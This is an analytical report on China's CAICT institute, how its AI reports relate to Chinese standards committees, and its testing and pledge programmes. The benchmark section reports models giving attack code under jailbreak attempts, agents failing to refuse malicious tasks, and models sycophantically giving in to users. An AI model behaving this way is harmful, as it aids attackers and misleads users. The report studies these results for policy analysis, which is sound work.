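# CAICT's AI reports: how they shape Chinese standards and how foreign analysts read them

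## What CAICT is and where it sits in Chinese standard-setting

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a Beijing research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy and telecommunications. CAICT publishes reports on artificial intelligence and other digital technologies. Its staff also help run committees that write technical standards, programmes that test AI products, and an alliance of AI companies.

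CAICT's reports have no legal force, but analysts outside China translate them for clues to official thinking, and some of the same ideas later appear in standards and tests that Chinese companies encounter. It is less clear whether the reports led to those standards and tests, or whose views the reports express. Both answers depend on what kind of body CAICT is, which committees it helps run, and which decisions belong to other bodies.

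### Telecoms origins and official duties

CAICT used to be called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR). People in the industry still sometimes used the old name when DigiChina, a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, described the institute in New America's *Profile* (2018). The profile's subtitle called CAICT "more than a brain trust" because the institute also helped certify 5G equipment. Chinese ministries were then running trials, overseen by MIIT, to certify that the equipment met performance and technical standards. CAICT was a key technical certifier in the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, the 5G development body that MIIT had formed with the state planning commission and the science ministry, so a company selling 5G equipment in China would have dealt with CAICT as an examiner.

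CAICT had a similar role in cybersecurity. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and it was one of the outside technical organisations that could take part in security reviews of network products under that law. It helped oversee industry alliances for MIIT and had its own internet law research centre. Its senior staff wrote articles giving the ministry's view of technology trends.

The 5G trials are long over, but CAICT still combines research with testing and verification. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) reported in its newsletter *工信部拟筹建人工智能标准化技术委员会* (2024) that it had authorised CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute to verify companies against one of CCSA's standards on running databases. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety policy, accurately described CAICT in a 2026 issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China as both a think tank and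 one of the country's most prominent government-backed testers of AI safety.

CAICT staff also explain government policy to industry. *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (王, 李 and 王, October 2026) covers an industry conference where Wu Tongning, a deputy director of CAICT's AI institute, explained a programme for cultivating companies that supply AI applications. Wu also took questions on AI standards. Listeners at such an event have little reason to separate the institute's opinions from the ministry's, which is one reason CAICT's reports are hard to interpret.

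### White papers, blue books and research reports

CAICT calls its publications white papers, blue books or research reports, and it uses these labels loosely. The front matter of its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, has two titles, one containing "blue book" and the other "research report". (The Chinese word *anquan* in both titles can mean "safety" or "security".) The second title also includes the year 2025 and the number 202510, which probably marks the tenth report in that year's series. CAICT dated the publication January 2026, so the year in a title can differ from the year of publication.

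CAICT does not seem to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. DigiChina's translators worked on a July 2018 CAICT white paper on big data security and a September 2018 one on blockchain security. CAICT cites its own reports on AI governance and safety from 2021 and 2022, and two from 2024.

CAICT signs the reports as an institution and holds the copyright. The cover of the January 2026 report lists no individual authors, but in the preface CAICT thanks twelve organisations for guidance and support. Four are universities or legal research institutes. The rest include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, the Postal Savings Bank of China, China Mobile and China Unicom. The report also cites several of them as examples of good practice, including the bank for the two-way filter on its customer-service model and China Mobile for its internal guide to AI safety risks. This complicates claims about the reports'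 influence, because a practice that appears first in a CAICT report and later in a standard may have started in a company that supplied material for the report and then sat on the committee for the standard.

The same preface shows how CAICT builds on its earlier reports. CAICT took its summary of what governance requires from the *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2021) and the *AI Governance Blue Book* (2024), and drew on the *AI Safety Framework* (2022) and the *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024) for the problems that companies face. It then added a new scheme called "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology. The verticals are model development, system deployment and application use, the three points at which a company can act. For development, for example, CAICT recommends screening training data and deliberately attacking the model to find weaknesses.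 For deployment, it recommends scanning the open-source software the model runs on, and for use, it recommends access controls and watermarks.

Much of the supporting evidence is CAICT's own as well. The report contains results from the institute's tests, such as a hallucination rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. It also describes a safety benchmark and a set of company pledges that CAICT organised, and a sector standard on managing AI risk for which CAICT leads the drafting. So the report is partly a survey of the field and partly an account of the institute's programme. The chain of citations is good evidence that CAICT has worked on the same problems for five years, but it doesn't show that anyone else took up the ideas.

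CAICT offers the framework as guidance for industry, and nothing in the report is binding on companies. CAICT ends the preface by asking readers for criticism and corrections.

### National, sector and association standards

A standard has a legal status that a white paper lacks. Article 2 of China's Standardization Law (全国人大常委会, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017) defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform, and divides them into national, sector, local, association and enterprise standards. Local and enterprise standards play little part in CAICT's AI work.

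National standards carry the prefix GB and come from the State Administration for Market Regulation, which houses the national standards authority. *工信部：将加速“人工智能+”系列标准落地工业、交通、医疗* (陈, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the regulator approved seven national standards on how AI agents connect with one another. An MIIT official spoke at the press conference, reflecting the ministry's strong interest in national standards even though another agency approves them.

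Sector standards, which some translators call industry standards, come from the ministry in charge of an industry. Those for communications have the prefix YD. According to CCSA's summary, the market regulator's rules forbid using sector standards to set qualifications, licences, approvals or the powers of regulators.

Association standards have the prefix T/ and come from bodies such as CCSA. They are the newest of these types. They entered the Chinese system with the Standardization Law that took effect in January 2018, according to *Standards and legislation in China* by the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations.

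Chinese law makes some national standards mandatory. The other national standards and all sector standards are voluntary, though the law encourages their use. Most AI standards are voluntary, but a company may still have good reasons to follow them. In December 2025 the authorities published three voluntary national standards on large AI models, covering general requirements, testing and service capability. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explains that the drafters meant them to support two binding sets of rules, on synthetic content and on generative AI services. Developers must comply with those rules, and following the standards is an obvious way to show that they do.

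Experts at the meetings SESEC attended thought some technical guidance documents, on AI agents and on grading the intelligence of consumer devices, might become voluntary or even mandatory national standards after a trial period.

### The committees and CAICT's seat in each

Committees draft these standards and other authorities issue them. CAICT's position varies a good deal from one body to the next.

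| Body | What it produces | CAICT's position |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Company pledges, joint tests, working groups | Leading role; CAICT launches pledges and tests through it |
| CCSA TC602, the association's AI committee | Research that precedes a formal standard; drafts of association standards | Indirect: TC602 supplies drafts to MIIT/TC1 |
| MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI committee | Sector standards | Runs the secretariat; Wei Kai is secretary-general |
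| TC260 WG9, the AI safety group of the national cybersecurity committee | National standards on AI safety | Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs |
| SAC/SC42, the national AI subcommittee | National standards on AI in general | None at the top; another MIIT institute runs the secretariat |

CAICT's strongest position is in MIIT/TC1. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) describes it as the first standards committee that the ministry has set up for itself. MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, placed the secretariat at CAICT and made the institute responsible for working conditions and funding. CCSA's August 2024 newsletter reproduced this arrangement while the plan was open for comment. ChainCatcher's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has established a Standardization Technical* (2024), a short news item from the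 day the committee was announced that December, also lists CAICT as the secretariat. ChainCatcher is a cryptocurrency outlet and would be weak evidence alone, but its report agrees with the ministry's plan.

CAICT runs the secretariat of MIIT/TC1, but this does not give it control of the committee. The committee began with 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the three state telecoms carriers, and Peking and Tsinghua universities, according to Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI*. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* lists the chairman as Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CAICT handles the continuous work between meetings, and its Wei Kai reports to the members on progress. That work has grown quickly. By April 2026 the committee had more than 1,000 member organisations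 and eight working groups, and 23 of its sector standards were in force or at least issued, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*.

Those figures were presented at an AIIA meeting in Wuhan, where the list of speakers shows how closely the bodies around MIIT overlap. A deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department set out its priorities. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, spoke about trends in the technology and said that safety work had to advance along with deployment. Wei Kai reported for MIIT/TC1. Nan Xinsheng, a vice-chair of TC602, said that committee would do preliminary research and either pass mature results to MIIT/TC1 or turn them into CCSA association standards. An idea from CAICT can therefore reach companies through several bodies whose officers already know one another. This overlap is a problem for outsiders,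 because endorsements from three bodies may come from much the same group of people.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, lies outside this circle but also writes standards on AI safety. CAICT experts already sat on important TC260 working groups in 2018. In March 2026 the committee created WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, its chairman is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair, alongside officials from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. CAICT therefore helps lead WG9, but three of the other four leaders come from bodies with security duties, and MIIT does not direct TC260.

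SAC/SC42 has the main responsibility for national standards on AI in general. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another research institute under MIIT, which also publishes white papers, including the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). SC42 is the Chinese counterpart of the AI subcommittee run by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. By December 2025, the plans SC42 had made with a national coordinating group covered 344 standards, 136 of them national standards and 208 sector standards. SESEC saw room for competition between SC42 and the younger MIIT/TC1, perhaps because both committees work on sector standards and on some of the same subjects, such as the testing of large models and AI for robots.

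MIIT is involved in both committees and has an institute in each secretariat, so this is not a contest between the ministry and a rival agency. Xiong Jijun, an MIIT official, chairs SC42's parent committee, and three of the vice-chairs come from MIIT departments, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026). But CESI has the older claim to national standards and to the work at ISO and IEC. In November 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) covered a press conference on 29 foundational international AI standards whose development China leads. The officials in that account came from the market regulator and CESI.

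### Who writes the binding rules

Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public answer first to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data regulator. Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, identifies it in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. The agency also set up the system under which developers register their models and have them tested before release, and TC260, with its new safety group, is subordinate to it. Sheehan warns that the internal politics of these agencies are hard to see from outside, but their formal duties are divided fairly clearly.

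Sheehan calls MIIT "Tech Support". The ministry co-signs the Cyberspace Administration's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, often through CAICT and the industry standards bodies, which set standards and carry out tests and certification. CAICT may therefore influence how a company shows that a model is safe, but the Cyberspace Administration decides whether the company has to. CAICT's January 2026 report fits this division. In its survey of Chinese policy, CAICT attributes the draft rules on human-like AI companions to the Cyberspace Administration, and the 2025 enforcement campaigns to the same regulator under its Communist Party name.

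MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, leads on some binding rules. The science ministry had pushed for compulsory ethics reviews of research in sensitive fields, including AI, but Sheehan notes that MIIT took over when the requirement became a final regulation in 2025. MIIT therefore has more direct authority over AI ethics than over chatbots or recommendation algorithms, though CAICT itself cannot issue regulations in either area.

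## How ideas in the reports become standards

CAICT can describe a problem in a report and offer terms for it, but the ideas become a standard only if a committee takes them up. They usually pass through AIIA, the industry alliance, and TC602, the research committee of the China Communications Standards Association. They then go to MIIT/TC1 and finally to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which issues sector standards. A few projects also go to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

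### From a report to a sector standard

CAICT chooses the subjects of its own reports, but one recent report came from inside the standards system. Wang Yuntao, who directs the office of MIIT/TC1's secretariat, released a research report on AI standardization at the committee's plenary on 31 December 2025. According to SESEC, the report reviews the state of the field and proposes directions for future standards. CAICT runs the secretariat, so the people who recommend what to standardize also manage the committee's daily work. The committee released a database of more than 1,200 AI terms at the same meeting. The terms come from published standards, which limits how far new vocabulary from a report can enter the system through the database.

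At the next stage, companies and institutes propose topics and do early research through AIIA and TC602. AIIA had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups in February 2026, and it had published 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications in the previous year, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. TC602, which dates from March 2018, has 14 working groups and called in April 2026 for papers on subjects that might later need standards. A topic advances from this stage only if a working group adopts it, and some topics get no further than an AIIA specification.

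Mature work from TC602 then goes to MIIT/TC1 or becomes an association standard. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* covers a July 2025 meeting at which Wen Ku, CCSA's chairman and an adviser to MIIT/TC1, said the two committees had divided their responsibilities clearly and coordinated their preliminary reviews. An association standard is a finished standard that companies can use, but it doesn't carry the ministry's name.

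In MIIT/TC1, a working group reviews each proposal and the ministry makes the final decision. SESEC reports that 88 standards had passed working-group review as of 30 December 2025, 52 were waiting for ministry approval, 18 were under research and 22 were waiting for final approval. It does not explain how these categories differ. The 52 were probably projects waiting for permission to start and the 22 were probably finished texts, because Chinese ministries normally approve a standard at both stages.

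SESEC reported from the April 2026 AIIA meeting that the ministry had issued 23 of the committee's sector standards by 9 April, and that another 261 were in early research or proposed as formal projects. The 23 may be largely the 22 texts that were awaiting final approval in December, in which case that step took about three months. The early stages have about eleven candidates for every standard issued, so a proposal is much more likely to be held up there than at the ministry's final approval.

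The latest official count is from August 2026, when Xin Guobin, an MIIT vice minister, said that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to People's Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That count covers the whole country, including the work of other committees, so it can't be read as growth from MIIT/TC1's 23.

### The ministry's plan for AI standards

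The committees choose projects within a plan that the government has already set. MIIT issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* in June 2024 with the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the national standards authority. The guidelines divide AI standards into seven parts, which run from basic terminology, through computing hardware, key technologies, products and industrial uses, to safety and governance. MIIT's Science and Technology Department alone wrote the January draft, and it gave the public two weeks to comment.

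The four agencies wanted more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. August's figure of nearly 200 is not enough to tell whether China met the first target, because it includes older standards and Xin did not define "key". But the target was modest, since MIIT/TC1 alone had issued almost half of the 50 by April 2026, and SAC/SC42, the national AI subcommittee, was also publishing standards.

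Once a topic is in the guidelines, a committee has good reason to start work on it whether or not CAICT has written about it. A standard that follows a CAICT report on the same topic may therefore not be a result of that report.

### The robotics benchmark

A standard for testing embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a robot or another physical body, has completed most of this process. The draft, numbered 2024-1328T-YD, is titled *Artificial Intelligence—Key Technologies—Benchmark Testing Methods for Embodied Intelligence*. "Key technologies" is also the name of one of the seven parts of the 2024 guidelines, and embodied AI is one of the twelve subjects in that part. The project was therefore filed under the ministry's own scheme.

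Judging by its number, the project seems to have been registered in 2024. MIIT/TC1 was set up only that December, so it probably inherited the project from CCSA, which had handled communications standards. By the end of 2025 the text was ready for approval.

By then it was also the basis of a project in the ITU standards arm's Study Group 21, which works on multimedia and related technologies. This put a Chinese test method on an international agenda, but starting a project is an early step. The study group's members can change the text or let it lapse, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a government makes them binding.

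Before either approval, CAICT's AI institute used the draft and an embodied-intelligence laboratory to run a first round of tests, called EAI Bench, under its Trustworthy AI programme. The round covered nine real-world scenarios and what SESEC's English text calls seven "ontology types". This is almost certainly a mistranslation of *benti* (本体), which means "ontology" in philosophy but the body of the machine in robotics. Six companies completed the tests. SESEC gives no names or scores, so the round shows that the method could be used but provides little evidence of how good it is.

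In April 2026 SESEC reported that China's first sector standard on embodied intelligence had recently come out. The report did not give the title, but the timing fits this standard.

CAICT's role is clear in the testing and the committee's secretariat, but it is harder to find a CAICT report at the start of the standard's history. The earliest record is a project number from the same year that the ministry put embodied AI in its plan.

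### Rival committees

SAC/SC42 and its parent committee, TC28, are also working on embodied intelligence. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a new TC28 working group on the subject, which brought together more than 90 representatives of robot makers, research institutes and users. Its four listed projects cover simulation platforms, operating systems, a system for collecting data and training robots, and "general performance requirements and test methods". The last project could overlap heavily with the MIIT/TC1 benchmark, and robot makers might eventually face two official methods for testing the same machine.

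The "Z" in the four project numbers marks them as national guidance documents, a category below a full national standard. In 2026 the standards authority prominently launched the guidance on grading smart devices and connecting AI agents, and SESEC thinks such documents may become the basis for conditions on selling in China. Guidance documents also let TC28 claim a new subject before the technology is settled enough for a full standard.

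CAICT also has a role in this route. Its experts reviewed the device-grading documents in June 2026 with experts from CESI, Huawei and other companies. But CESI has the stronger position, and one of its vice presidents is TC28's secretary-general, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week*. Both institutes belong to MIIT, so the ministry could settle the rivalry.

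MIIT gives MIIT/TC1 and SC42 much the same instructions. In December 2025 its chief engineer told MIIT/TC1 that standards work should be "fast, superior, and strong". The same month, an MIIT official used the phrase "rapid, superior, and robust" at SC42's meeting, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025*. These are probably two translations of one Chinese slogan. Both committees heard it from the ministry, so finding it in documents from both would not show that one had copied the other.

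Ideas can also become standards through TC260, the cybersecurity committee, which is outside MIIT's control. Its main statement on AI is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised every September since. The framework classifies risks, then sets out technical and management measures against them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them as the main changes in the 2025 edition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework was not binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. It also reported that TC260 and the national cybersecurity emergency response team published version 2.0 with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration.

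TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) newly emphasizes AI that carries out tasks. In the preface, TC260 warns of more automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. One appendix is a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and another sets out basic principles for trustworthy AI.

That second appendix covers the same subject as CAICT's best-known work, but CAICT has no documented role in version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that drafted it, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, and describes the rest only as other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. CAICT could be among them, especially as Wei Kai is a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group, but that is a guess.

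CAICT's name is also missing from a related TC260 document, a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI that the committee's secretariat published in January 2026. CESI comes first in the list of drafting organisations, which also includes banks, ministries' data centres, security testing bodies and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The list ends with "and others", so the omission suggests but does not prove that CAICT was not involved.

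### Tracing "trustworthy AI"

Trustworthy AI is the easiest concept to trace through these documents. CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company JD, tried to turn general principles into engineering practice in their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They recommended techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without pooling it, and differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals in a dataset. They also wanted more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence.

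CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* centers on five characteristics: AI should be reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about responsibility, and diverse and inclusive. An obvious way to check whether the paper shaped later standards is to look for these characteristics in them.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contains a draft pledge by AIIA that set out the same principles two years before the 2021 white paper. Articles 5 to 9 cover safety and control, transparency and explainability, privacy, clear responsibilities, and diversity and inclusivity, in the same order as the white paper. Article 8 also calls for new kinds of insurance. In Article 11, AIIA proposed to make such principles measurable, help write standards for them, and build the ability to assess them.

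A national expert committee on AI governance, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), published eight principles dated 17 June 2019. They cover many of the same topics as AIIA's pledge, under different headings. One calls for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and eventually "trustworthy" (可信赖). The translation of AIIA's pledge came out on the same date, so AIIA cannot have taken its list from the published principles, though the two groups may well have consulted each other.

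The next comparison is between the 2024 guidelines and GB/T 45288.2, a national standard published in February 2025 that sets out how to test large AI models.

| White paper, 2021 | AIIA draft pledge, 2019 | MIIT guidelines, 2024 | GB/T 45288.2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Safe and controllable | Robustness and reliability | Consistent answers to repeated questions |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent and explainable | Explainability | No criterion |
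| Data protection | Protect privacy | Data safety, in a separate group of standards | Privacy rules for the test data only |
| Clear responsibility | Clarify responsibilities | Traceability and ethics review, a loose match | No criterion |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Diversity and inclusivity | Fairness | Scores for harmful content, including discrimination |

The guidelines include most of the themes but don't present the five characteristics as a group. They mention robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness and explainability, along with ethical risk assessment and ethics review, under the heading "governance" rather than "trustworthy AI". Anyone planning AI governance standards in 2024 would probably have included most of these subjects.

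The national standard is further from the white paper. It divides a model's abilities into understanding and generation, and lists tasks such as classifying text, solving mathematical problems and writing code. It requires at least 200 test items for each ability and three runs, with the results averaged. For answers that need human judgment, assessors give scores from one to five for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, obedience to instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. The last two or three relate to trustworthiness, but they don't reproduce CAICT's framework.

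The foreword lists more than 70 drafting organisations, but neither CAICT nor JD is among them. CESI is listed first, and the others include Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Tsinghua University and the Chinese arm of Siemens. The standard cites only other national standards.

This standard's expertise on trustworthiness may have come from people already involved in SC42. Xue Yunzhi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, whom SESEC identifies as head of SC42's working group on trustworthiness, is listed among the standard's drafters. CESI's association had issued related standards on assessing algorithms and machine learning models in 2018 and 2019, well before CAICT's white paper.

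This standard shows no clear trace of the white paper. That is only weak evidence against CAICT's influence in general, because the standard mainly covers what models can do and comes from a committee that CESI manages. A sector standard from MIIT/TC1 on risk or trustworthiness would be a fairer test, since CAICT people would be more likely to have written it.

### Where the shared wording came from

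Even if the language of such a standard closely matched the white paper's, that would not prove the wording came from the paper. The paper's language has at least three sources, and wording from any of them could have entered a standard without the paper.

Some of the wording came from the top of the Chinese government. The preface quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI's "security, reliability, and controllability". A committee that wrote "reliable and controllable" into a standard could have been following Xi, the 2019 principles or CAICT, and a reader could not tell which from the wording alone.

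CAICT also drew openly on foreign work. The white paper's preface cites the G20's 2019 AI principles. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang 2023), a set of slides, describes how CAICT arrived at its main themes by analysing documents from around the world, and refers to a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Soon after the white paper appeared, Matt Sheehan found in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) that the five characteristics were close to the definition used by the OECD and matched a 2020 framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly. Deloitte is unlikely to be the source, however, since AIIA had nearly the same list in 2019. Chinese and foreign writers were more likely drawing on the same existing ideas.

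Shared authors may also explain similarities between the reports and the standards. Wang Yuntao, who presented the five characteristics in 2023, now directs the MIIT/TC1 secretariat's office. The committee's secretary-general, Wei Kai, presented AIIA's annual report in February 2026. If CAICT staff help write a report, an alliance specification and a sector standard, the three would probably have similar wording. CAICT would then have had real influence through its staff, but the standard might have looked the same had the report never come out.

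Dated drafts would help show whether a phrase in a standard came from a CAICT report or from another source. The report is a more plausible source if the phrase first appears in a committee's drafts after CAICT publishes it, and a less plausible one if the phrase was already in a ministry plan. The explanatory notes that drafters prepare for Chinese standards may also list their sources, and comments on a draft can show who asked for a change.

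The most persuasive evidence that CAICT's reports influence standards would be something peculiar to CAICT appearing in a standard that CAICT people did not draft. General words like "transparent" are useless as evidence. The "two horizontals and three verticals" scheme from the January 2026 report would be better evidence, because few other writers would arrive at it independently.

TC260's Framework 3.0 slightly resembles CAICT's three verticals, but the resemblance is too ordinary to show that TC260 borrowed from CAICT. The framework's safety guidance covers developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them, while CAICT's verticals are development, deployment and use. Engineers everywhere divide a product's life in much this way, and Wang's 2023 slides already had a similar division into planning, development and testing, and operation.

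## How the reports are tied to tests, certificates and company pledges

CAICT can apply the ideas in its reports without waiting for a standards committee. It tests AI products itself, and through AIIA it asks companies to sign safety pledges. Companies can decline both, although they have commercial and political reasons to take part.

### From application to certificate

CAICT starts a round of testing with a public call for applicants. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes the plan for 2026. Companies would register their products, and CAICT would test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicize the results. The call covered models, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. One test was for coding models, another was for AI smartphones,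 and a third measured how much programming an AI system does on its own.

CAICT needs written criteria for each test. It can use a published standard, as it does when it checks companies' database operations for CCSA, or a draft, as it did with robots. A company tested against a draft may receive a certificate for requirements that later change.

Some tests give products a risk grade, and others give a pass. Companies usually publicize the results themselves. 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026) is a typical announcement, from the AI company Unisound. In July 2026, Unisound's agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with other software) for business and government customers passed CAICT's first safety evaluation of such products. On the same day, a second Unisound product passed a "trustworthy agent" registration, and the company joined an open-source community that CAICT had started.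 All three were announced at a conference that CAICT co-hosted.

Unisound gained an endorsement from a ministry's institute, which is useful for selling to customers who worry about security. Its announcement doesn't give scores or the number of products that failed. Neither the announcement nor ChinAI's account of the 2026 call mentions a fee, so it is unclear whether applicants or the government pay for the tests.

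### The programme came before the white paper

The Trustworthy AI programme began before CAICT's 2021 white paper. CAICT invited companies to submit products for its first "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, as MacroPolo noted, and published the white paper in July. In November it issued the first certificates, for facial recognition systems, according to *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022). CAICT worked on these with AIIA, whose 2019 draft pledge had already called for such assessments.

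In recommending tests, the white paper was partly describing something CAICT had already begun. CAICT staff had probably been drafting the paper for some months before July, so the paper and the testing programme may well have grown out of the same work. The paper could still have helped the programme by explaining the tests to companies and attracting applicants.

Sheehan noted in January 2022 that MIIT's leaders had not yet issued their own policy on trustworthy AI, and thought doing so would be a strong sign of support. The ministry has since gone some way towards this. In July 2026 it approved a CAICT-led sector standard on managing AI risk, which took effect on 1 November (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*).

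### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for AI models, in April 2024. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to deliberate attacks, and safety in applications. The published results from 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to AI Safety in China.

The most detailed results CAICT has released come from its coding tests. It tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The ratings came out in July 2025, and another issue of AI Safety in China describes the fuller results CAICT released that November.

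CAICT tested the models for faulty code and for willingness to help with cyberattacks. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models also refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to get around their safeguards. These results are worrying, though the models are now more than a year old. Anyone can download an open-source model, so CAICT probably didn't need the developers to apply. That makes these tests better evidence about Chinese models in general than tests limited to developers who volunteered.

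CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output under attack had risen by 200%, or tripled. This figure is harder to interpret because ChinAI's summary does not include the starting rate. A rise from 20% would be alarming, but a rise from 0.1% would be much less so. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT also found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote out before answering. A test that checked only final answers could miss such material.

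CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. It added "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added agent safety and safety in particular industries, though the published results cover much less.

| Area in version 2.0 | Results known to be public |
|---|---|
| Content, attacks and applications, from the 2024 version | Resistance to attacks in 2024; hallucinations in 2025 |
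| Frontier safety | Cyber misuse only, from the 2025 coding tests |
| Particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport | None |
| Agents and agent platforms | On-device agents in early 2026; passes for business agents in July 2026 |

The early 2026 tests found that agents running on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. Testing only what the agents wrote would have missed this second, more serious problem.

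CAICT does not seem to have published a full set of results from the June and July round. Its newest figures come from a separate third-quarter test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. 新浪网's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that 26 models gave in to users 9.4% of the time on average, and that the worst did so 25.5% of the time. Eleven models had rates below 5%, 14 had rates above 10%, and only one was in between, so the average describes almost none of them. A buyer would need to know which group a model was in, but the announcement doesn't name any of the models.

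The gap in frontier testing fits CAICT's priorities. In its November 2025 report on AI safety, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave self-awareness and loss of control medium-low priority because it considered them very harmful but unlikely soon. It also observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. Three months later, CAICT added frontier risks to the benchmark. This shows that CAICT wants to cover them, but not yet that it can test for them well.

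CAICT may soon have competition from another body under its own ministry, MIIT. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies to help build a different safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered current frameworks inadequate for complex governance needs. Its benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories.

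### The company pledges

AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had 17 initial signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. In six commitments, they promised to:

- set up safety teams and manage risks throughout development and use;
- test models before releasing or updating them;
- protect training data and users' data;
- secure the hardware and software that AI systems run on;
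- disclose their safety measures and explain what their models can and cannot do;
- study the risks of newer uses, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The text has no deadlines or penalties and doesn't appoint anyone to check.

The pledge closely resembles one that mostly Western companies signed at the Seoul AI summit seven months earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The Chinese pledge goes further on data, infrastructure and open-source models, but is looser on risk limits. The Seoul signatories agreed to define levels of risk they would not accept and to plan what to do if a model reached them. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which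 leaves them more room to decide what is acceptable. Singer thought MIIT's backing, through CAICT and AIIA, gave the promises extra weight in China.

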